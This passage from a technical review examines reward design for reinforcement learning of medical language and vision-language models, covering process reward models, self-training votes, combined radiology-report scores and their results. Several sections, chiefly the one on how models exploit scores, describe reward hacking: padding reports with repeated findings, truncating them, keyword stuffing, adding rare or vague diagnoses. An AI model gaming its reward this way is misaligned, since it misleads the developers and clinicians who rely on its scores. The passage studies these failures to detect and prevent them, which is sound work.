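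Using the lowest score instead of the average was essential. Suppose an answer's three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, with a mistake in the last. The average is 0.67. If the model adds six safe statements that score 0.99 each, such as repeating the patient's age and symptoms, the average rises to 0.88 although the mistake is still there. The minimum stays at 0.2 until the model improves the faulty step.

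In the experiment on five-option MedQA, training on the average step score pushed the reward close to its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. Training on the minimum step score raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and the reward levelled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to added steps diluting mistakes in the average. The reward and accuracy curves fit this explanation but don't show what those steps contained. Because each additional step can lower the minimum, training on it favours short chains of cautious statements over thorough reasoning.

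### Where the supervision went

PROSE is label-free in that it uses no correct answers to the questions it trains on, but its process reward model, Med-PRM, did learn from correct answers. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained Med-PRM on reasoning about 10,178 MedQA training questions and 500 questions from each of three other sets. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the correct answer to each question, along with passages from sources such as clinical guidelines and textbooks, and had it label every reasoning step as right or wrong. They instructed it to fail any explanation that did not match the correct answer.

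The labels cost only about $20, because exam writers and guideline authors had already done the expensive work. One physician and two senior medical students checked a small sample of 180 steps from six questions. Gemini's labels correlated with theirs at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. PROSE gained most on DDXPlus, which Med-PRM did not train on, so what Med-PRM learned is not limited to the exams in its training data.

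Med-PRM did less well in an independent test. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the step labels. Med-PRM flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of the correct ones. If its results on different steps were independent, it would accept every step of a correct five-step chain only 1% of the time. PROSE can still learn from such strict scoring, because GRPO only requires better chains to score higher than worse ones. However, a sound answer can lose its reward because of a false alarm on one step.

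Zheng and colleagues also trained their own process reward model with and without the physicians' corrections. The corrections raised the share of wrong steps it detected from 70.1% to 76.7% and cut the share of error-free reasoning chains that it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%. Clinicians' work therefore still improves the reward model, which can then score any number of answers.

A reward can work without any clinical supervision, but then it has no clinical content. In *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on length, variety of words and punctuation. An explanation with fifty different words and a full stop earns the maximum, whether or not it is true. Training made the explanations longer, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not measure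 medical correctness.

### Self-training with images

The experiments with PROSE and Med-PRM used only text. A process reward model for images would have to check statements such as "the left lung base is white" against the scan, which a text-only model cannot do. Self-training methods for vision-language models have instead kept agreement as the reward and changed how they measure it.

*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) sets each answer's reward to its share of the samples. In the four-option example above, the rewards for A, B, C and D would be 0.35, 0.45, 0.12 and 0.08, and the advantages would be +0.03, +0.81, −1.75 and −2.06. Training would no longer push down the correct answer, A, but it would still favour the incorrect answer B most.

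TTRV adds a bonus when the answers to a question are concentrated on few alternatives (low entropy). In the published formula, this bonus is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Yet Singh and colleagues report that removing it cut the gain on questions about diagrams from 9.5 percentage points to 1.5. Either the code differs from the formula, or results vary considerably between runs.

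Singh and colleagues tested TTRV on 16 datasets, none of them medical. Using only 20 unlabelled examples from each set, it raised accuracy by an average of 24.6 points in recognising images and 10.0 points in answering questions about them. It lowered accuracy in two cases where accuracy was already low, from 23.4% to 13.3% on satellite images and from 17.0% to 11.1% on a general question set. Ordinary majority-vote rewards made a model worse on four of five sets. Twenty images are probably too few to teach a model what hundreds of objects look like, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the training restores abilities that earlier fine-tuning had weakened. If so, it would not help with a disease the model never learned to recognise.

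Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-Evo*, applied self-training to medical images. Free-form answers often say the same thing in different words, which splits the vote. Med-Evo therefore turns each of 32 answers into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors, and treats the answer nearest to this centre as correct. For open questions, the reward is

$$r = 0.85\, r_{\text{exact}} + 0.05\, r_{\text{words}} + 0.10\, r_{\text{meaning}}$$

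The three parts measure exact match, word overlap and closeness in meaning, so a correct answer in different words can earn at most 0.15. For yes-or-no questions, only an exact match counts. The semantic centre also has a weakness in medical use, because "left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" probably have similar vectors.

The table gives the accuracy (%) that Xu and colleagues measured on closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers.

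| Model | Test set | Before training | Majority vote | TTRV | Med-Evo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SLAKE | 68.73 | 72.68 | 63.66 | 78.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQA-RAD | 68.53 | 68.13 | 62.55 | 69.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQA-Med | 56.88 | 55.96 | 55.04 | 57.79 |
| MedVLM-R1 | SLAKE | 61.41 | 71.27 | 68.45 | 71.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | VQA-RAD | 49.00 | 57.37 | 59.36 | 61.75 |
| MedVLM-R1 | VQA-Med | 44.04 | 38.53 | 44.95 | 48.62 |

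Med-Evo has the best score in every row, but some of the margins are tiny. The percentages fit test sets of 355, 251 and 109 closed questions, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's gain on VQA-Med would be just one more correct answer. The same model's recall on open questions in SLAKE rose from 34.70% to 39.38%.

Med-Evo's lead on closed questions is also hard to explain. If every answer is just "yes" or "no", the centre of the answers is always closer to the more frequent one, so Med-Evo picks the same answer as a majority vote and gives the same rewards. Its lead would then have to come from training on the open questions, from answers with extra words, or from chance.

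Neither project tested for the collapse that Fan and colleagues found. Such a test would require training on the same images and questions in both answer formats. Majority-vote training left accuracy below the starting level in three of the six rows above, which hints at a collapse, but the largest drop, from 44.04% to 38.53%, is only about six questions. With Med-Evo itself, reward and accuracy rose together during training on SLAKE.

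The risk may be greater for radiology reports. Two sampled reports seldom match word for word, so the vote would have to be taken on each finding separately, as present or absent. With only two options, all the wrong votes on a finding go to the same answer instead of being split among several.

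## Training directly against a combined reward

Developers who train report models with GRPO usually score each draft against a reference report. Every score misses some errors, so many developers combine several scores into one reward. They then have to decide how to weight each score, which is partly a clinical decision.

### Adding scores together

The usual combined reward is a weighted sum:

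$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y)$$

Here $r_k(y)$ is the value of score $k$ for draft $y$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights alone do not determine how much each score matters. GRPO compares drafts of the same report, so a score has influence only if it differs between the drafts. In this invented example, the clinical score has a weight of 0.7 and the wording score a weight of 0.3:

| Draft | Clinical score | Wording score | Weighted sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each score is scaled first |
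|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.408 | −1 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.456 | +1 | −0.4 |

Draft B gets the higher combined reward although it is clinically worse, because the wording scores differ by 0.30 and the clinical scores by only 0.06. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music notation into programs, warns of this effect.

A sum also hides which scores a draft did well on. If one draft has the right diagnosis in the wrong format and another has the wrong diagnosis in the right format, their totals may be equal, and the model learns nothing from either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore compute a separate advantage for each score, add the advantages (last column of the table), and rescale the totals over the whole training batch. For a small model learning to use software tools, this raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly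 formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. They did not test the method on medical tasks. With radiology scores, it could magnify clinical differences too small to measure reliably.

Some rewards are much easier to earn than others. When Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded mathematics models for both correct answers and short ones, the models learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped. Halving the weight on brevity had little effect. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With this rule and separate advantages, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Similarly, a report model could be rewarded for wording only when its main findings are right. Gulluk and colleagues apply a condition in the other direction, giving a draft no reward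 for content if its format is wrong, because the software cannot reliably separate its sections.

Developers often set the weights by rule of thumb. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system for writing case reports on rare diseases, gives four of its six reward parts a weight of 0.20 each. In a comparison of five sets of weights, the default weights had the highest average result, 71.68, against 69.83 without the reward for finding the right source article.

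Even a purely clinical reward can contain a conflict. Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct, and recall is the share of true findings that the report includes. A model can raise its recall by reporting more doubtful findings, but its precision then tends to fall. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, make the balance adjustable:

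$$R_{\text{clinical}} = \lambda \cdot \text{precision} + (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{recall}$$

During training, the model receives a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 with each case, so users can choose the value later. F1 was highest at $\lambda = 0.3$, with a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.656. A screening programme might want a lower $\lambda$ to miss fewer abnormalities, and a clinic confirming a diagnosis might want a higher one. Clinicians still have to judge how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed finding, but they do this once, when they choose $\lambda$, instead of in every comparison of two reports.

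### UniRG-CXR's two-stage reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues built UniRG-CXR on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. Microsoft's *UniRG* reports that the training data included over 560,000 studies, with 780,000 images of 226,000 patients from more than 80 institutions. It describes the model as a research prototype not validated for clinical use. The model receives a frontal X-ray, the reason for the exam and, where available, the previous X-ray and its report.

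Training began with three passes through the data (epochs) of supervised fine-tuning. GRPO followed, with 16 drafts per case. For the first epoch of GRPO, the reward was

$$R_1 = 0.370 \cdot \text{BERTScore} + 0.253 \cdot \text{SembScore} + 0.377 \cdot \text{RadGraph F1}$$

SembScore measures how similar two reports are across CheXbert's 14 observations. The reward's weights come from RadCliQ, so radiologists' error counts influenced the reward, although no radiologist judged UniRG-CXR's drafts during training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also list BLEU as a target, but their formula gives it no weight.

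The second epoch added CheXprompt, a score for which a large language model counts the clinical errors in a draft by comparing it with the reference report. For $n$ errors, the extra reward is

$$\frac{0.5}{n + 1}$$

Correcting a report's only error raises this reward from 0.25 to 0.5. Going from four errors to three raises it only from 0.10 to 0.125, a tenth as much. The second stage therefore increases the reward most for perfecting drafts that are already good. If all the drafts for an image contain several errors, the three older scores may still determine which draft ranks highest.

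### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Liu, Zhang and colleagues first compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on MIMIC-CXR alone. They report the reciprocal of RadCliQ, so higher is better in every column.

| Training | BERTScore | SembScore | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.293 | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.437 | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
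| Both | 0.449 | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning on two scores but was clearly worse on RadGraph F1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that RadGraph F1 depends more on exact phrasing, which fine-tuning teaches directly. Combining the two methods worked best, but that run also trained for five epochs instead of three.

The full recipe reached 1.23 on MIMIC-CXR. The next table shows how much worse simpler versions did.

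| Reward | Stages | Drift penalty | Drop in 1/RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One | No | 11.4% |
| Combined | One | No | 4.9% |
| Combined | Two | No | 2.4% |

Combining the scores made the largest difference. The second stage and the drift penalty each added about the same amount. Training with only a language model as judge reached just 0.77. But this comparison favours the full recipe, because its reward consists largely of RadCliQ's components. A model trained with a different judge could write good reports and still score poorly on RadCliQ.

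When the reward included CheXprompt, the number of errors per report on 1,024 validation cases fell steadily. Without CheXprompt, the number fluctuated and did not improve consistently, so optimising similarity to the reference report was not enough to reduce the errors that CheXprompt counts.

The finished model also had fewer errors than two earlier models, MedVersa and MedGemma:

| Model | Reports with less than one error | Reports with four or more errors |
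|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 21.3% | 14.8% |
| MedVersa | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| MedGemma | 3.1% | 43.5% |

The paper's text describes the first group as having less than one error, but a figure caption gives "one or fewer", so some of these reports may contain an error. A bigger problem is that CheXprompt was also part of the reward. UniRG-CXR was trained to lower this error count and the other two models were not, so some of its lead may exist only because CheXprompt misses some of its errors.

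Metrics left out of the reward are better evidence. One of these, RaTEScore, also improved. It compares medical entities such as diagnoses and body parts, and allows for synonyms. BLEU, which had no weight in the reward, was also higher than for earlier models, but it is a weak measure of clinical content. The F1 values for individual diseases are not independent evidence, because they come from CheXbert, which also supplies SembScore. Four radiologists rated UniRG-CXR's reports above those of three other models, which suggests that the gains are not confined to the reward.

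Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without IU-Xray and tested it on IU-Xray and 11,815 private studies. Its 1/RadCliQ was 2.01 on IU-Xray, against 1.48 for both MedVersa and MedGemma, and 1.11 on the private studies, against 0.92 for MedGemma. The improvement therefore carries over to new hospitals, although both tests use the score that the reward was built from.

Copying the patient's previous report is a useful baseline for follow-up scans. It scored 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the number of earlier visits. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher, at 0.89 to 0.93, while UniRG-CXR scored 1.34 to 1.39. UniRG-CXR did best when nothing had changed since the last scan (1.48) and worst when the disease had receded (1.19), where the old report is less helpful.

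The tests found no significant differences by sex, age or race, but they used only 200 studies from CheXpert Plus. Among women, the score was 1.13 for white patients and 0.92 for others, but the sample is too small to tell whether that gap is real.

### Wording and clinical accuracy, together or in sequence

In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model should learn wording and clinical accuracy at the same time. Their reward is CheXbert F1 plus $\gamma$ times BLEU-2, a version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to two words. In the sequential version, $\gamma$ is 0 at first and 0.25 later.

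| Reward | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, then F1 and BLEU-2 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards from the start makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style. However, the loss in accuracy is only 0.004, which could easily be chance. The results give clearer evidence that the sequence improves the wording without lowering F1.

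F1 was also the reward, so it is a weak measure of clinical progress. The full method, DEER, also gives extra weight to words that strongly affect CheXbert's labels and selects which cases to train on. With 20% of the training cases, it reached an F1 of 0.516, compared with 0.502 for ordinary GRPO. But GREEN fell from 0.278 to 0.258 and RadGraph F1 from 0.262 to 0.231. Neither score was part of the reward, so the model may have become better at producing the labels CheXbert detects without writing better reports overall.

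Mixing the rewards from the start does not always cause a conflict. Chen and colleagues gave wording a weight of 0.1 and clinical accuracy 0.9 throughout. F1 was 0.571, up from 0.459 with the wording reward alone, and BLEU-4 was 0.159, up from 0.153. These F1 values pool all labels, so they are not comparable with DEER's. The smaller weight on wording may have helped, but the models and training methods also differ.

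*Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite order to DEER. Its reward first emphasises wording and medical terms, then gradually shifts to a language model's judgment of accuracy, relevance and completeness. This reached a RaTEScore of 0.544, against 0.525 with equal weights throughout. The order may not explain the improvement, because the shifting schedule raises the language model's weight to 0.9, while the fixed version keeps it at 0.5. A fair comparison would also include a fixed weight of 0.9.

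One report from the early phase described "diffuse interstitial opacities" but also said that the lungs were clear. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this contradiction to reward hacking, with the model piling up medical terms. Their formula makes that easy because it adds a bonus for each listed keyword in the draft, up to a cap, whether or not the reference report contains it.

The choice of clinical score matters outside chest X-rays too. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) reports an F1 of 18.7 for a fine-tuned CT model. GRPO raised it to 29.7 with ROUGE, which measures word overlap, and to 32.7 with a language model as judge. A more detailed reward based on individual clinical findings raised it to 39.1. RadGraph gave the smallest gains as a reward, although UniRG-CXR's first stage gives it the largest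 weight.

### Open-ended answers across types of image

Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *MediX-R1*, extended combined rewards to free-form answers about many types of medical image. They trained on about 51,000 questions, of which some 16,000 concerned microscope images and 6,000 X-rays. There was no fine-tuning stage. The reward has four parts, each worth either 0 or 1 before weighting:

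| Part | Condition for earning it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Qwen3-4B decides that the answer means the same as the reference answer | 0.5175 |
| Similarity in meaning | The vectors of the two answers have a similarity of at least 0.8 | 0.3375 |
| Format | The reasoning and the final answer are in the required places | 0.10 |
| Image type | The model correctly names the type of image, such as CT | 0.045 |

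A wrong answer in the right format can still earn a reward of 0.145. Mullappilly and colleagues call the reasoning "annotation-free" because nobody has to write example explanations, but experts still have to provide a reference answer to every question for the judge and the similarity score.

The next table gives average results on text-only and image benchmarks. Each trained version also includes the format reward.

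| Reward | Text only | Images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| Exact wording | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Similarity only | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge only | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and similarity | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| All four parts | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Rewarding exact wording and similarity alone left the model worse overall than before training, and using the judge's score alone barely helped. Combining them improved both kinds of task. Rewarding the image type had a surprisingly large effect for a weight of 0.045, which again shows that the weight of a reward component is a poor guide to its influence.

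Mullappilly and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the weight between the judge and similarity. The overall results were 0.582 for an equal split, 0.589 with more weight on the judge and 0.579 with more on similarity. They consider these results similar, but the spread of 0.010 is more than half the gain from adding similarity to the judge. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of either difference is due to chance.

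The evaluation used Qwen3-14B as its judge, a larger model from the same family as the judge in the reward, so the two may make the same mistakes. Replacing it with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 mini changed the results by only about 0.005. Five medical experts also compared answers from four models without knowing which model produced each one, and they chose MediX-R1's in 72.7% of cases. They judged the answers against the reference answer, so they did not interpret the images independently.

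Both main parts of the reward failed in obvious ways when used alone. The similarity score gave full marks to a single hyphen when the correct answer was "Renal artery". The language-model judge accepted a sentence with an unfilled placeholder, "[insert your answer here…]", when the answer was "Lung". Mullappilly and colleagues therefore gave no similarity reward to answers that were very short or mostly punctuation. Combining the parts also helps, because a meaningless answer must score well on both to earn the full reward, but it helps less with errors that both parts share.

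Reports remained much harder than short answers. The largest version of MediX-R1, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 0.736 over all benchmarks but only 0.350 on writing chest X-ray reports. That corresponds to about 1.75 on the judge's scale from 0 to 5, where 2 means a weak match with major errors or omissions. The starting model already averaged 0.698 over all benchmarks, so reinforcement learning added only 0.038.

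### What reinforcement learning adds

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, examined where such gains come from. They used MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images sorted into classes, and asked three questions about each model:

- Does its image encoder capture the information needed? They froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output.
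- How often is the model's single most likely answer correct (Accuracy@1)?
- How often is at least one of $K$ sampled answers correct (Pass@$K$)?

On images of blood cells, the classifier was 96.2% accurate using the encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, but the full model answered only 13.2% of the questions correctly. The encoder had captured differences between cells that the model could not name. OctoMed, which builds on Qwen2.5-VL with extensive medical fine-tuning, reached 76.0%. On images of kidney tissue, the encoder itself was a limit, and the classifier reached only 48.3%, compared with 71.6% for a specialist image model.

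Jeddi and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL and OctoMed on three tasks. The training mainly made the models more consistent on questions they already answered correctly some of the time. The gain in Accuracy@1 depended on the initial Pass@16. Gains often carried over to closely related images but hardly at all to a different type of image, and Pass@16 sometimes fell. Fine-tuning, by contrast, widened the range of questions a model could answer at all.

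UniRG-CXR's first comparison partly fits this account. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning nearly matched fine-tuning on RadCliQ, which suggests that the general-purpose model had already learned a good deal about chest X-rays. DEER's results seem to count against this account, because reinforcement learning raised F1 from 0.385 to 0.516. However, Lu and colleagues kept the language part of the model frozen during fine-tuning and trained the whole model only in the reinforcement stage. Some of the gain may come from training more of the model rather than from the reward.

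### When to collect data instead

Jeddi and colleagues propose a rule based on their findings, in which developers choose a target level $\tau$ and measure Pass@$K$ on a small validation set. If Pass@$K$ is below $\tau$, they should collect relevant examples and fine-tune the model. If it is above $\tau$, they can use reinforcement learning to raise Accuracy@1, while checking that Pass@$K$ does not fall. The researchers applied this rule to OctoMed, using only 8,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%, although accuracy did not change on one benchmark and fell by half a point on another.

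Pass@$K$ can be misleading when questions have few answer options. A model that guesses at random among four answers has a Pass@16 of $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or 99%. Developers should compare the result with that of random guessing, or use a smaller $K$.

For reports, the same test has to be applied to each finding separately. A model that mentions a pneumothorax at random in 10% of its drafts will mention it at least once in 16 drafts for 81% of patients. Comparing its rate of mentions in patients with and without the condition is more useful, with labels that radiologists have confirmed on the image. If the model mentions a pneumothorax in 30% of drafts for patients who have one and in 3% for those who do not, reinforcement learning has a correct tendency to strengthen. If both rates are 10%, the model does not recognise the condition, and rewarding the drafts that happen to be correct may only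 teach it to mention pneumothorax more often.

Improving the reward is then unlikely to be the best use of effort. If the encoder captures the condition, fine-tuning on more reports that describe it may be enough; otherwise, the encoder needs training on suitable images. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that a reward for the whole report gives imprecise feedback on single abnormalities and does not directly improve how the model represents them, and it adds training on the relevant image regions. Whether or not the encoder captures the condition, radiologists may have to find and label cases of the conditions the model cannot recognise.

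Adding more ordinary cases may help little. Lu and colleagues had their model write ten reports per image and favoured images for which the reports differed on the diagnosis. Training on the selected 20% of cases gave the same F1 as training on all of them. GRPO learns nothing from a group of drafts that all have the same reward, and the share of such groups fell from 35.5% to 16.9%. The selection needs no labels, so a hospital could choose the cases first and ask radiologists to report only those. But if the model misses a disease in all ten reports, the reports do not differ on it, and the method gives that image a low priority. Radiologists would have to look for such cases separately.

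## How models exploit the score and how to detect it

When a model exploits its reward, its reports usually change in ways that a developer can measure without a radiologist. The clearest sign is a change in length. Training with GREEN has roughly doubled the length of chest X-ray reports, while training with RadGraph F1 has halved it.

### Padding

In CheXalign, Hein and colleagues at first chose the settings for each training method, such as the strength of DPO's drift penalty, by picking those with the highest GREEN score on validation cases. The DPO model they picked this way wrote 140.2 words per report, compared with 55.8 for the original CheXagent and 58.4 for the radiologists. Most of the extra text repeated earlier statements, exactly or in other words.

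Repeating a true statement raises the score because GREEN counts it twice. Adding safe steps raises an averaged step score in much the same way. In the training pairs, the chosen reports were only 7% longer than the rejected ones (an average of 56.3 words against 52.7), but DPO made the model's reports two and a half times as long. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO also amplified a slight preference for length.

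Their remedy, length-controlled GREEN, divides the score by the relative length $v$, which is the number of words in the draft divided by the number in the reference report:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v, 1)}$$

Under LC-GREEN, a draft with a GREEN score of 0.33 scores 0.165 if it is twice as long as the reference and 0.33 if it is half as long. In the earlier example of a report that falsely denies an effusion, repeating the two true sentences could raise GREEN from 0.67 to 0.80. But it would also lengthen the report from 10 words to 16, so LC-GREEN would fall to 0.50.

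The table shows the average number of words per report on the validation set, depending on which score picked the settings.

| Model and method | Picked by GREEN | Picked by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent before training | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| Length-controlled DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| CheXagent-2 before training | 46.8 | 46.8 |
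| DPO | 60.9 | 54.7 |

Even length-controlled DPO doubled the length of the reports when its settings were chosen by GREEN score, because GREEN scores were highest with a very weak length term (a weight of 0.001). Choosing the settings by LC-GREEN score instead led to a length term ten times as strong.

Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN only to choose among trained models. They lacked the computing power to rebuild the preference pairs with it and train again, so the pairs still favoured longer reports. The effect shows in tests on CheXpert Plus, which comes from a different hospital. There, DPO raised CheXagent's GREEN score by 30% but its LC-GREEN score by only 10%. For KTO, the gains were 37% and 31%.

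Reports can get longer during training without being padded. CheXagent-2's reports were shorter than the radiologists' at first, and training brought them closer to the radiologists' length. The versions of CheXagent-2 with the highest and lowest GREEN scores also wrote reports of similar length. But a normal average length can hide repetition within individual reports. In one report, the trained CheXagent-2 wrote "There is no pneumothorax" and a few sentences later "There is no evidence of pneumothorax", then did the same for pleural effusion.

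LC-GREEN doesn't penalise repetition until the draft is longer than the reference, and it penalises useful detail when the reference is very short. At the Seoul hospital where the median report had five words, a correct 20-word draft would keep only a quarter of its score.

Models can also pad a report with normal findings, which are usually true. *RadAgent* (2026), which describes a system for reading chest CT scans, warns that GREEN gives normal and abnormal findings equal weight. If a reference lists one tumour and nine normal findings, a fixed template with the same nine normal findings scores 9/10 without mentioning the tumour. LC-GREEN doesn't fix this, because the template is no longer than the reference. CRIMSON avoids the problem by ignoring normal findings. The RadMatch score of Corbière and colleagues counts only errors, so extra correct statements cannot improve it.

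### Truncation

Gundersen and colleagues tested how the choice of reward affects the same model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on over a million examples of chest X-rays with text to produce RadVLM. They then trained RadVLM with GRPO four times, each with a different reward and a weak drift penalty of 0.01. One of the rewards was GLEU, a variant of BLEU.

The table shows the results on MIMIC-CXR. Lower is better for RadCliQ, and higher is better for the other scores.

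| Reward | RadCliQ | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RadVLM) | 1.14 | 29.1 | 19.0 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 0.86 | 32.7 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 0.93 | 33.1 | 23.9 | 61.6 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 0.92 | 33.7 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 209 |
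| RadGraph F1 | 1.20 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 93 |

With RadCliQ as the reward, GREEN rose from 29.1 to 32.7. This is fairly good evidence that the reports improved, because GREEN is not one of RadCliQ's components and the reports became shorter, so padding cannot explain the gain. GREEN was slightly higher still with BERTScore and GLEU as rewards, but Gundersen and colleagues caution that the greater length of those reports may account for part of the difference.

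With RadGraph F1 as the reward, only RadGraph F1 improved. Every other score got worse, and the reports lost more than half their length. Training with RadCliQ raised RadGraph F1 much further. One possible reason is that the reward was a stricter version of RadGraph F1 than the one in the table. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) explains that the "partial" version, which the table shows, matches entities and checks whether they have any relations, while the "complete" version, which served as the reward, also requires the right type of relation and the right target.

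A strict score of this kind can favour drafts that report little. Suppose the reference contains ten entities. A draft with three entities, all correct, has an F1 of 2 × 3 / (10 + 3) = 0.46. A draft with ten entities, four of them correct, has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (10 + 10) = 0.40. The shorter draft scores higher although it contains fewer correct entities, so a model that is unsure of most entities scores best by reporting only those most likely to be correct.

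Schwartz and colleagues found a similar weakness on ReXVal. RadGraph F1 matched radiologists' judgments of which of two reports had fewer false findings in 67% of pairs. For missed findings, it matched their judgments in only 50% of pairs, no better than chance. The figures for GREEN were 71% for false findings and 69% for missed findings.

The simplest remedy is to combine RadGraph F1 with other scores. RadGraph F1 is one component of RadCliQ and caused no visible harm there. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* averages three versions of RadGraph F1, from lenient to strict, and adds CheXbert label rewards that give rare findings more weight.

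An extreme form of truncation is to give no answer at all. Gundersen and colleagues also trained a version of RadVLM that reasons before it writes the report, and some of its outputs never reached a report. The reward was the negative of RadCliQ, so an average report from the starting model earned about −1.14. If a missing report had earned 0, the model could have gained by never finishing. They therefore set the reward for a missing report to −3. (Reasoning did not help much in the end, with a RadCliQ of 0.87 and a GREEN score of 32.9.)

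### Keyword stuffing

*REVA-PO*, a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for chest X-ray reports, shows that RadGraph F1 can also score nonsense higher than a correct report. In its example, the reference report describes a normal chest. One candidate report does the same in fluent English. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and continues in that style.

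| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| List of keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

RadGraph's extractor does not check whether the sentences make sense. The keyword list also copies the reference's terms, such as "heart size", while the readable report uses the synonym "cardiac silhouette".

The example shows that the score can be exploited, but not that training will lead a model to exploit it. In *REVA-PO*'s experiment, using RadGraph F1 as the reward brought small improvements instead of a collapse. F1 for the 14 disease labels rose from 0.474 to 0.480, and BLEU-4 from 0.118 to 0.123. The drift penalty may explain the difference from RadVLM, because *REVA-PO* normally sets it at about 0.10, ten times RadVLM's value. A fine-tuned model gives gibberish a very low probability, so a strong penalty discourages training from producing it.

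Models that name diagnoses can exploit a score in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case, which raised the chance of a match. The automatic checker also favoured diagnoses so vague that they fitted many diseases. The remedy is to penalise answers that are too vague or that contradict the correct diagnosis or basic medical knowledge, for example by naming a disease that the patient's sex rules out. An answer counts as too vague if it also matches most of the related but wrong diagnoses listed in the original case record, so this check again relies on earlier clinical work.

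### The case for BLEU as a reward

*REVA-PO* uses BLEU-4 alone as its reward, even though that score barely changes when a report wrongly denies a finding. The paper argues that a model can raise RadGraph F1 by stuffing a report with keywords. It also reports that F1 for disease labels varied so much between drafts of the same report that training with it always collapsed early. BLEU-4 varies less and gives a list of keywords a low score.

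The paper also measured how often BLEU-4 and label F1 would push the model in the same direction, using four sampled drafts for each of 2,130 validation images. Before reinforcement learning, 75.6% of drafts were above their group's average on both scores or below it on both, and the same draft ranked highest on both scores for 61.9% of images. After training with BLEU-4, these figures rose to 80.5% and 78.2%. The training also raised label F1 from 0.474 to 0.506 and RadGraph F1 from 0.220 to 0.246.

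RadVLM's good results with GLEU support the argument. However, part of the rise in agreement may only reflect drafts becoming more alike, since four identical drafts count as full agreement. Label F1 is also just another comparison with the reference report, and BLEU-4's rankings of ReXVal reports for the same image matched radiologists' rankings no better than chance. Those reports came from other patients, though, so they differ from one another in different ways than a model's drafts do. Lu and colleagues trained successfully with CheXbert F1 alone, so label F1 does not always cause a collapse.

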